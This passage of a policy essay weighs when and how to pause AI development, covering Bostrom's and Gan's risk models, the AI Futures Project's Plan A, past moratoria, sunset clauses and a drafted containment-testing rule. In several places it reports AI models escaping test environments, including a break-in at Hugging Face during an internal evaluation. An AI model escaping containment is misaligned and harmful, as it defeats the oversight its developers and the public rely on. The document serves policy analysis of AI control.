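Waiting achieves little when research is very slow, and a short wait is enough when it is very fast. The 10 percent row shows how much the premise matters: under it, launching is better than waiting even with a 19 percent chance of killing everyone. Another year of research would cut that chance by only about 2 percentage points, while 2.5 percent of the people alive would die during the year.

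Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes available, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. He therefore advises moving quickly to AGI and then pausing before full deployment, often for months or a few years, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In a version of the model with safety tests, the best plan is to launch early if the tests go well and wait longer if they don't, rather than set a fixed date. Bostrom adds that the tests are useful only if the people in charge let the results change their decision.

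He also lists ways a pause could go wrong, including a brief moratorium that "calcifies into a de facto permaban". One cause is procrastination. A government could put off the restart each time the date arrived, just as a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water can keep waiting another minute. A pause could also become permanent even if everyone's preferences were consistent. If the people in charge were always fairly young and healthy, each generation of them might sensibly prefer to wait a few more decades, and by then others like them would have taken over.

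Bostrom thinks competition would usually prevent endless delay. A leading company that pauses alone has to end its pause once a rival catches up. An international body with wide discretion and no rivals faces no such pressure, so the kind of pause that best prevents racing is also the most likely to go on too long.

### Whose lives count

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom focuses on people alive today and values mainly their wellbeing, leaving out most of their other preferences. Häggström cares about future generations too, and he doubts that many people would accept a serious risk of extinction for the chance to live to 1,000. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence, and points out that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent.

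Bostrom states his premise openly, leaves the wider view for later work, and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but the advice to move quickly has little support for anyone who rejects the premise. The gap between a few years and 10 million years exists mostly because the two calculations differ in whom they count.

The warning about a permanent ban applies whether or not the premise is true. If superintelligence could eventually be made safe, a ban that outlasted the danger would deprive future people of its benefits too.

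### Danger from waiting and danger from advancing

In most of Bostrom's models, AI poses no danger until it is launched. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, assumes that existing systems are also dangerous during a pause, and compares AI development to climbing a mountain. A climber faces some risk each day spent high up and some on each stretch climbed. Gan calls the first risk "state hazard" and the second "step hazard", a distinction Bostrom drew in 2014.

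In the model, the danger of a catastrophe in any month is

[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the best model, and h(F) is the danger of having a model that capable in use. Making the model more capable adds a danger of k(F) per unit of progress, so this second danger depends on how fast the company advances. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of about 0.69 in S halves both dangers.

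A pause removes the risk from advancing to more capable models, but the risk from the current model continues for as long as it is in use. Going slowly without learning anything is worse than going fast, because the company takes the same dangerous steps and spends longer at each level of capability. If safety research achieved nothing in Gan's scenario, a rule that reserved most computing power for customers and safety work would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

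A pause is therefore worthwhile only if the company learns enough during it. Assuming it afterwards continues along the same path, an extra month of pause reduces the total danger by about

m × A − w

where m is the safety knowledge gained in the month, A is the danger still ahead, and w is the danger of keeping the current model for another month. Gan's scenario covers the same 18 months of full-speed development as Gan's model of the race between companies. At the start, m is about 0.086, A is 1.39 and w is only 0.002, so a month's pause reduces the danger by about 0.117, or more than 8 percent of the total. After about 16 months at full speed the result turns negative, because the current model has become dangerous and little danger remains ahead for new knowledge to reduce.

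So learning first usually beats pausing later. In the scenario, a 12-month pause at the start, with the computing power for capability research moved to safety, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. Waiting could still be better for two reasons. More capable models might make safety research more productive, and lessons from early models might not apply to later ones. Gan tests both:

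| Assumption | Best month to start the pause |
| --- | --- |
| Safety research stays equally productive and its lessons last | 0 |
| Research becomes three times as productive by the end | 0 |
| Half the knowledge stops being useful by the end | 2.1 |
| Both of these changes | 9.2 |

Even in the last case, waiting until month 9.2 leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 30 percent for pausing at the start.

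This conflicts with Bostrom's advice to save the pause for the end. The disagreement depends largely on how dangerous a finished system is before its release. Bostrom accepts that systems close to AGI could make the world more dangerous, which he says would be a reason to keep the pause short. The Hugging Face break-in began during an internal evaluation, so for now Gan's assumption looks closer to the truth. If companies learned to contain their models reliably, a late pause would look better.

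### A year of learning

Gan then asks whether a government could promise both that the danger will never exceed a set level and that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late. The 12-month limit is the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long a rival would need to catch up. The limit on danger is about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies.

In one plan that can keep both promises, the company puts all its computing power into safety research for a year, then follows the development path it would have taken anyway. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so after the year's delay, the same path needs only an eighth of the company's computing power instead of half. The company uses the rest for safety, and customers get nothing until the end of month 30.

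The plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of the services they would have received over five years, including all the value from the first two years.

These results depend on how productive safety research is. Gan's benchmark assumes that a month of research at the usual level of effort removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger 5.8 times. At the benchmark rate, that takes at least 17.2 months, even if all the company's computing power goes to safety research. The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted 12. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as the benchmark (17.2 ÷ 30), no plan can keep both promises.

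The year-of-learning plan needs at least 69 percent of benchmark productivity, because the company also has to develop new models and each step adds some danger. The plan leaves an 8 percent risk at exactly that productivity and a 2 percent risk at the full benchmark. If a government could rule out productivity below the benchmark, it could choose a version that sacrifices less, with 7.5 months of learning. That version gives up 4.1 percent of five-year services and leaves an 8 percent risk.

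All these numbers rest on judgements. The 18 months and the 75 percent again come from the AI Futures Project, and Gan sets the benchmark to match the group's guess of a 40 percent risk under regulation. Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. In surveys that Gan cites, the median AI researcher put the overall risk much lower, at 5 to 10 percent. A lower figure wouldn't change the productivity thresholds if the government tightened the limit on danger to match. Gan also assumes that companies obey the rules, and the year-of-learning results depend on early lessons keeping their full value.

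The model also shows that a government that ends a pause on a fixed date can't know in advance how much danger will remain, while one that waits for danger to fall to a set limit can't know how long the pause will last. In Gan's scenario, a rule that slows development just enough to stay under the limit causes a 12-month delay if safety research is as productive as the benchmark. The delay is 25 months at half that productivity and 52 months at a quarter.

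A pause "until it is safe" lasts longest when safety research is going badly, which is also when each extra month achieves least. If researchers have learned almost nothing after a year, another year of the same work is hard to justify as a pause. The government should then change the research, let development resume, or admit that it wants a ban.

### Plan A and stored-up progress

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), published in July, proposes a much longer delay than Gan's 12 months. The United States and China would postpone superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040. In its scenario, Plan A, the two countries reach a deal in 2029, AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The AI Futures Project recommends the plan but doesn't predict that governments will adopt it. Larsen told Axios that development would take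 "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

Plan A has a stated horizon, unlike the open-ended pause that Barnett feared. But that horizon, 2040, is the year superintelligence arrives in the scenario, not a date on which the restrictions lapse. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, says the decade before 2040 is for solving alignment, spreading the technology's power widely and keeping the process reversible. Somebody would still have to decide whether researchers had solved alignment. A critical response, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the deal details how to make the use of computing power visible to governments but has no decision procedures. Without them, it is unclear how the two countries would settle a dispute about whether to go on.

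Plan A could also end badly, because it restrains software while computing power keeps growing. There are good reasons for this approach, since chips are easier to monitor than ideas, and having plenty of them lets companies use safer but less efficient methods, such as models that reason in readable words. But if the deal collapsed, all that computing power would be available for a race.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* estimates how much faster runaway AI improvement would be if the Plan A deal broke down. In its estimate, computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and each tenfold increase makes runaway improvement about five times as fast. If the deal broke down in 2033, the runaway phase would be 25 times as fast as it would have been without the deal. In 2040 it would be about 600 times as fast, so progress that would have taken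 a year could take a day or less. Companies would also have years of published methods that the deal had stopped them from using.

Under the plan, each country would put its data centres within the other's reach, the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada, so that either side could destroy them if the other cheated. Forethought doubts that a government would destroy them. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres only by accepting the loss of its own, along with factories and robots that might by then make up most of its economy, so it could choose to race instead. An option this damaging to its holder deters cheating only if rivals believe the holder would use it.

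Forethought leans towards the opposite approach, in which governments stop the growth of computing power and let software improve slowly. It argues that this preserves option value, because governments can add chips later if improving software proves too dangerous, but will be very reluctant to tear down data centres they have already built. But software leaks easily to secret projects, and the resulting models may be harder to understand. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer overall.

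Stored-up computing power can also reduce risk. In Gan's model, a company that pauses early and then resumes with more computing power passes through each dangerous level faster. A 12-month pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even if the company learned nothing during it. The same pause would raise the chance if it began after month 12.8. But this assumes that a step is no more dangerous when taken quickly. That is doubtful if people have days rather than months to notice a problem, and Gan accepts that a faster catch-up could then add risk.

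### How much good design can fix

Defenders of a pause can say that Barnett and Bostrom describe badly designed pauses. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the plan, offers some support for this. The co-author puts the chance of a great future at 95 percent if a ten-year version of the plan is carried out well, 50 percent with a crude ten-year slowdown, and 20 percent with no slowdown. The co-author warns that a slowdown that starts too early or is badly run can leave the world worse off, but still thinks a simple one is probably better than none.

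These are one person's guesses, and the 95 percent assumes that events follow the scenario. A colleague who studied how such deals fail put the chance of a breakdown or serious decline at about 50 percent within ten years, or about 7 percent a year if the risk is constant. Good design might lower that figure, but the risk would recur every year of a long pause, and under Plan A each year's extra computing power would make a collapse more dangerous.

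### Three moratoria that ended

Three earlier halts to research and technology show what helps a pause end. Two lasted a few years at most, and the third lasted half a century.

| | Recombinant DNA | Virus experiments | Supersonic flight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Began | July 1974 | October 2014 | 1973 |
| What stopped | Certain experiments that put new genes into bacteria | US funding for work that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | Civil flights faster than sound over US land |
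| Task to finish | Agree on safety precautions | Assess the risks and write a review policy | None |
| Who had to act | An international meeting of scientists | A federal advisory board, then the government | Nobody in particular |
| What ended it | Agreement on containment in February 1975 | A review process in December 2017 | A presidential order in June 2025 to repeal the ban |

The first halt was voluntary. A group led by the biochemist Paul Berg wrote a letter asking scientists to put off experiments that might, for example, spread antibiotic resistance or carry genes from cancer-causing viruses into bacteria. The letter also called for a meeting to decide what should happen next. Seven months later, at Asilomar in California, scientists agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its risk, but they kept holding back the most dangerous experiments. The National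 Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976.

The pause on virus funding lasted much longer, partly because it had no deadline. The advisory board reported in 2016, the White House issued guidance in January 2017, and the health department adopted its review process that December. Funding could then resume case by case. The pause ended because officials had finished a procedure, but people still disagreed about the risk, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind.

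The supersonic ban was a response to sonic booms, but the Federal Aviation Administration limited speed instead of noise. A manufacturer that built a quiet supersonic aircraft would still have needed special permission to fly it over land at full speed. Companies therefore had little reason to develop one, and without quiet aircraft the agency had little reason to change the rule. In 2018 Congress told the agency to review the ban every two years, but the ban stayed in place. Trump's 2025 order gave the agency 180 days to repeal it and called for a noise standard to replace it.

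Narrow scope helped the two shorter halts, both in biology, because most biologists could keep working and those who had to stop knew which experiments were affected. Scope can't be the whole explanation, since the supersonic ban was fairly narrow too. The biology pauses also had a task that somebody could finish and a group responsible for working out how to restart. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and many of the scientists at Asilomar had a strong interest in getting back to work.

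An AI pause could have the same features if it were meant to repair a gap in containment and a named body could check the repair and let training resume. A pause until researchers solve alignment would be much harder to end, because nobody has agreed what would count as a solution or who would decide when they had found one.

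## Devices that force a decision, and what they cost

The two biology pauses ended because particular people had a task they could finish. Legislators can build similar pressure into a policy. They can give it an expiry date, set a default that takes effect if nobody acts, define the trigger for action in advance, give the decision to someone who won't suffer for acting, or attach a visible penalty to waiting. All five devices remove some of the freedom that made waiting attractive, so they can also force a bad decision.

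### Expiry dates

An expiry date, or "sunset clause", ends a law on a set day unless the legislature renews it. This means the law's supporters need a majority to keep it, whereas normally its opponents would need one to repeal it.

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. Congress passed it in 2008 with an automatic repeal date, and every renewal set a new one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*, Congress made most of its changes to the law through these renewals. The repeal dates therefore gave critics regular chances to bargain, although Congress renewed the power every time.

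The 2024 renewal of Section 702 ran until 20 April 2026. As that date approached, Congress extended the law by ten days, as Guariglia (2026) recounts in *Keep Pushing*, and then again until 12 June. The House failed to pass another extension, and the law lapsed for the first time, according to EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026). CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reports that Democrats opposed an extension after President Trump chose Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies, so the breakdown wasn't caused by a review of the surveillance.

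The agencies kept collecting messages anyway, because a transition clause leaves existing court orders in force until they expire, on 17 March 2027 according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). The clause has a good purpose, since the agencies couldn't replace this material overnight and the government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it (Michigan Public, 2026). But it also meant that Congress could miss the deadline with little effect for nine months. In November, legislators were still arguing about whether to restore the law through the annual defence bill (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026).

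### Whether sunset clauses lead to real reviews

In *Effectiveness of sunset legislation and review clauses*, Wegrich, Shergold and colleagues (2005) found that expiry dates and review clauses had done little to reduce the burden of regulation in nine countries and the European Union. An approaching expiry date rallies the agencies, ministries and interest groups that favour a law, while the people who would gain from its end have few natural allies. The reviews mostly asked whether a law was achieving its aim and paid little attention to its costs. Governments also added expiry dates to get controversial bills passed, a practice that Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit criticise in *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation*.

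The Israeli parliament's record is a little more encouraging. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, found that most of the parliament's temporary laws expired, though they had little to do with experiment or better regulation. An expiry date can evidently end a law even if nobody learns much from it.

Many American states adopted sunset laws in the 1970s, usually for public agencies, but several had repealed or softened them by the 1990s. Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* suggests that the early reviews removed the least useful agencies, and the rest then learned how to survive a review. The Cicero Institute's *New Research* describes a study of the states from 1963 to 2022 by its own researcher, Ryan Quandt, which estimates that agency sunsets raised income per person by 27 to 60 percent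 over time. That effect is far too large to be believable for a review procedure, and the institute campaigns on such policies. Quandt's more plausible conclusion is that the benefits come once, and only where the legislature might let an agency close and has the staff to examine it.

In AI policy, the effect of an expiry date depends on what expires. If policymakers do nothing, a safety rule with an expiry date lapses, while a rule that was only delayed takes effect when the delay ends. An AI safety rule may also lack organised supporters to defend it when it is due to expire, because the people it protects are more scattered than the companies it restrains.

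### Closing military bases by default

In 1977 the US Congress required long studies before the Pentagon could close a large base, which effectively stopped closures. Members could agree that the country had too many bases and still fight to save their own.

In 1988 Congress tried a different procedure, which it refined over the next few years. The Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)* sets out the steps. The defence secretary proposes a list of bases to close or reorganise. An independent commission checks it against published criteria and may change it. The president then accepts the whole list or sends it back. If the president accepts it, the closures go ahead unless Congress rejects the list within 45 days.

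Congress can reject the whole list of base closures but can't remove individual bases from it. Suppose 40 of the 435 members of the House have a base on the list. If the House voted on each base separately, each of the 40 could trade favours to save theirs. *BRAC History* points out that with a single vote on the whole list, saving one base means rejecting all the closures and taking the blame. The other 395 members have little reason to do that. A president who had accepted the list could also veto a rejection.

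The procedure worked well for four rounds, in 1988, 1991, 1993 and 1995. The commissions recommended changes at 97 major bases, and the Pentagon finished work on all 451 sites, large and small, on schedule in 2001. *Military Base Closures* cites an official estimate of $16.7 billion in net savings.

The one-time costs of the fifth round, in 2005, rose from $21 billion to $35.1 billion. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the round's expected value over 20 years had fallen by 72 percent, from $35.6 billion to about $9.9 billion. The Pentagon had used the round to pay for new buildings as well as to close old ones. An assistant defence secretary later said that the law had limited Congress's ability to oversee the costs. Members had to accept or reject the whole list, which kept them from removing an expensive project as well as from rescuing a favourite base.

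### A decider with nothing to lose

The base closure commissioners didn't have to face voters who had lost their jobs. That kind of protection helps in the safety rule example, where an official who feels all of the rule's drawbacks but only part of its benefit may never act.

But an official who is shielded from costs can make the opposite mistake and adopt a rule too readily. After one period of waiting, the safety rule is worth adopting once the danger is more than 38 percent likely. A director who felt the full benefit but only a tenth of the cost would adopt it at 4 percent. It would be better to choose someone who feels the same share of both, even if that share is small.

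Who appoints the decision-makers also matters. The defence secretary chose the members of the 1988 commission, and the Congressional Research Service records complaints that they were partisan in selecting bases. For the next three rounds, the president appointed the commissioners with the Senate's consent.

### The budget cuts that were meant as a threat

Congress tried a harsher default in 2011. Under the Budget Control Act, a bipartisan committee had to find at least $1.5 trillion in deficit reduction over ten years. If it failed, $54.7 billion a year would be cut automatically from defence and the same amount from other programmes, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Sequestration and Its Impact on Non-Defense Appropriations*. Both parties were supposed to want to avoid these cuts.

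The committee failed anyway. Congress then postponed the cuts from January to March 2013 and cancelled the first two months' worth, as *The Budget Control Act of 2011*, a Congressional Research Service report, explains. Between 2013 and 2019, Congress passed four laws that raised the spending limits.

A bad default produces a bargain only if everyone who has to agree expects the default to hurt them more than the bargain would. Suppose a compromise would do each party 30 units of harm and the automatic cuts would do each 50, so both should compromise. If they think a later Congress is 50 percent likely to cancel the cuts, the expected harm from the cuts falls to 25 and neither will compromise. The threat stops working once they put the chance of cancellation above 40 percent.

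The law still had some success. The Congressional Research Service, in *Were the Discretionary Spending Caps Effective?* (2023), notes that the kind of federal spending the law limited was lower every year from 2012 to 2019 than forecasters had projected before it passed. Some observers also think the limits made the parties negotiate more regularly, usually settling two years of spending at a time. The default may therefore have helped to produce several small bargains, though it didn't bring about a large one.

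### Rules that nobody wants to follow

The automatic cuts made sense as a threat, but their deeper weakness was that once the committee had failed, carrying them out in full could no longer make it succeed. Economists call this a time-consistency problem, where a rule that was wise to adopt can be unwise to follow later. If everyone foresees this, the rule may not influence anyone.

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave an example in 1977. A government announces that it won't build flood defences for new houses on a flood plain. If people believe it, they build elsewhere. But the government will want to protect any houses that are built there anyway, so people can ignore the announcement.

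An AI regulator could face the same difficulty. Suppose it threatens to take a model off the market if the developer misses a deadline for a safety test. Withdrawal would deprive users of 50 units of benefit and prevent 30 units of harm. The threat is useful if it makes the developer finish on time, but once the developer has missed the deadline, the regulator does better by granting an extension. If the developer expects that extension, it has little reason to finish on time.

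A smaller penalty can be more effective. The regulator could instead threaten to stop the developer from signing up new customers until the test is finished. This might cause losses of 10 and prevent harm worth 15, so the regulator would still want to do it after the deadline, and the developer should believe the threat.

A legislature can also make a rule harder to abandon by having it take effect automatically, as with the base closures. But mistakes then become harder to correct too, as the overspending of 2005 shows.

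### Triggers and budgets

A trigger fixed in advance lets people argue about what evidence should count before they know whom it will hurt. Like any strict stopping rule, though, it may miss a danger nobody foresaw. The people it binds may also rewrite it when they are close to reaching it, as AI companies have done with some of their thresholds.

Exemptions are another way around a fixed limit. Under the 2011 law, nearly $2 trillion of spending was exempt from the caps over ten years, mostly for emergencies and overseas military operations. Some of this was reasonable, since more than half of the emergency money came in 2020, during the pandemic. A limit with no exemption for emergencies would probably have collapsed that year.

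The remaining device is a budget for options. A department would list every option it is keeping open and the yearly cost of doing so, including the harm people suffer while it waits. It would have to keep the total below a ceiling. To add an option, it would have to drop another or show that the ceiling was too low.

The budget works only if it includes harms that involve no spending. Suppose a department has a computing cluster on call that costs 20 a year, a reserve of outside experts that costs 5, and a postponed safety rule whose absence does harm valued at 40. A budget that counts only money would list the postponed rule at zero and make the cluster the obvious thing to cut, even though the rule is the largest item once harm is counted.

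Estimates of harm are easy to dispute, however, and a department that wants to keep waiting can choose a low one, so someone outside the department should produce them. Partial budgets can also be evaded. The 2011 caps left out Social Security and other programmes that together typically make up about 70 percent of federal spending, and some critics argue that this encouraged legislators to move spending into uncapped programmes.

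### A speed limit that adapts

A rigid rule is easy to check but can go out of date. Making the rule adaptive lets officials follow the evidence, but also gives them more room to postpone decisions. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) ask what kind of rule works best when a regulator knows little about the company it regulates.

In their model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology and can't scale it back. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and a larger scale increases the benefit or the harm. People learn which partly by using the technology and partly as time passes. The company may know more than the regulator. It is also more willing to take risks than society is, because it bears less of the harm or captures more of the gain.

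Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive limit on how far a company can scale a technology. At each date, the regulator works out how far society would choose to scale it if it had only the public evidence, and forbids the company to go further. The company can scale more slowly without penalty. The limit rises sooner after good news and stays where it is after bad news.

Suppose that full use of a technology brings 100 a year if it is safe and does 150 of harm a year if it isn't, with equal chances. Using it at a tenth of full scale for a year shows everyone which is true, and nothing smaller does. Over two years, the average results are:

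| Rule | Value to society |
| --- | --- |
| Full use at once | −50 |
| A tenth in the first year, then full use whatever happens | −27.5 |
| A tenth in both years | −5 |
| No use | 0 |
| A tenth in the first year, then full use only if it is safe | 40 |

A fixed schedule and a fixed cap both do worse than a ban here, because neither adjusts to what people learn. The adaptive limit does much better than all three, even with an unreliable regulator. If the regulator would raise the limit despite bad news with probability q, the rule is worth 40 − 67.5q, which beats a ban as long as q is below 59 percent.

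The company's private knowledge can only improve this result on average. Because the company is keener than society to expand, it will stay below the limit only if it has learned something bad enough to worry society too. It may still go further than society would want. For example, a company that bears a fifth of the harm and privately thinks the technology is 85 percent likely to be dangerous would use the full tenth, at an average loss to society of 9. But averaged over everything the company might learn, society still gets at least 40, and Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule guarantees more.

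Some other rules, such as limits combined with taxes or payments, can match that guarantee. But Koh and Sanguanmoo show that only the speed limit is also time-consistent, meaning the regulator would choose it again at every date, at least when the technology has a finite number of possible levels. Under other rules, the company might change its behaviour to influence what the regulator does next. The regulator might also learn enough about the company to prefer a different rule, or lose its reason to enforce the old one as the technology spreads.

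To set the limit, a regulator would have to observe the technology's current scale and the public evidence about its effects, and estimate the benefits and harms at larger scales. It wouldn't need to know the company's motives or private research, which is an advantage. But even scale is hard to define for AI, since the number of users, the computing power and the abilities of unreleased systems can all grow at different rates. The regulator must also be able to stop the company at the limit. The model has only one company, so it doesn't cover a race between rivals, and a limit won't help if a company is more cautious than society would like.

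Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. In June 2026, the month before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, they thought AI was perhaps still some distance from needing any such policy.

### Rewriting one sentence

"We will regulate if serious risks emerge" is a typical promise in AI policy. It doesn't name an action, a finding, a person or a date. A government worried about AI models escaping from their test environments could replace it with this:

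> Each January and July, the national testing institute will run every leading AI model on sale through 100 standard containment tests. If a model escapes in three or more, or its developer refuses access, the developer must pass an outside containment test before releasing another model. The institute's director has 30 days to confirm or reject the result and must publish reasons. If the director neither confirms nor rejects it in that time, the requirement takes effect. This power ends on 31 December 2028 unless Parliament renews it.

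| Addition | What it gains | What it gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action: an outside containment test | Developers can prepare, and officials can't substitute another review | A better remedy found later would need a new law |
| Trigger: three escapes in 100 tests | Anyone can see whether a model has met it | It misses other dangers, such as help with weapons |
| Decider: the institute's director | One person has to answer for a delay | Ministers can't weigh wider interests, such as trade |
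| Default: the requirement takes effect after 30 days | Silence no longer favours waiting | The requirement may start only because the institute is short of staff |
| Expiry: 31 December 2028 | Parliament has to look at the results, and nobody keeps an unused power for ever | The danger may appear in January 2029 |

In the safety rule example, acting today is worth 50. Waiting is worth about 48 if a vague promise leaves only a one-in-three chance of action each period. If a clearer rule makes the government act after one period on a finding that is right 90 percent of the time, waiting is worth 67, which makes it better than acting today.

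The trigger will sometimes be wrong. A model that escapes 5 percent of the time would set it off in 88 percent of test rounds, and one that escapes 1 percent of the time would set it off in 8 percent. If two escapes were enough to set it off, those figures would rise to 96 and 26 percent. The government has to choose between missing dangerous models more often and burdening more developers whose models rarely escape.

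The required action is deliberately modest. A director could impose an extra test without much hesitation, because it might delay a developer's next release by only a few weeks. A rule that took the current model away from millions of users would protect them better if enforced, but the director would be under great pressure to find a reason not to enforce it.

Parliament could recover some flexibility by letting a minister suspend the requirement once, for 60 days, with published reasons. This would help if the test turned out to have a serious fault, but any developer that failed the test could also lobby the minister for a suspension.

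### Letting an option lapse openly

Sometimes the right decision is to give up the option. Suppose that by late 2028 no model has escaped in any round, and better containment has cut the chance of needing the requirement to 2 percent a year. If imposing the requirement when it is needed would bring a net benefit of 160, and the director is 90 percent likely to do so, holding the power for another year is worth about 3. If the tests cost 5 a year, Parliament should let the power expire. If the chance of needing the requirement were 20 percent, the power would be worth about 29 and Parliament should renew it.

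An option can also lapse if its holder waits until acting is no longer worthwhile, even if the danger is real. A government in that position should admit it, so that people can work on what can still help, such as repairing the damage.

In either case, the government should publish what the tests found, why it isn't renewing the power, and what evidence would make it start again. If it says nothing, others may go on relying on a safeguard that no longer exists. For example, a legislator might oppose a new safety bill because they think the institute can still step in.

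Congress openly gave up its base closure procedure. The authority expired in April 2006, and Congress has since regularly written a ban on new rounds into its annual defence laws. The Pentagon asked for a new round every year from 2013 to 2017 and estimated in 2017 that 19 percent of its infrastructure was surplus, so the refusal may well have been a mistake. But the Pentagon could plan on keeping the bases, and anyone who disagreed knew which provision to change.
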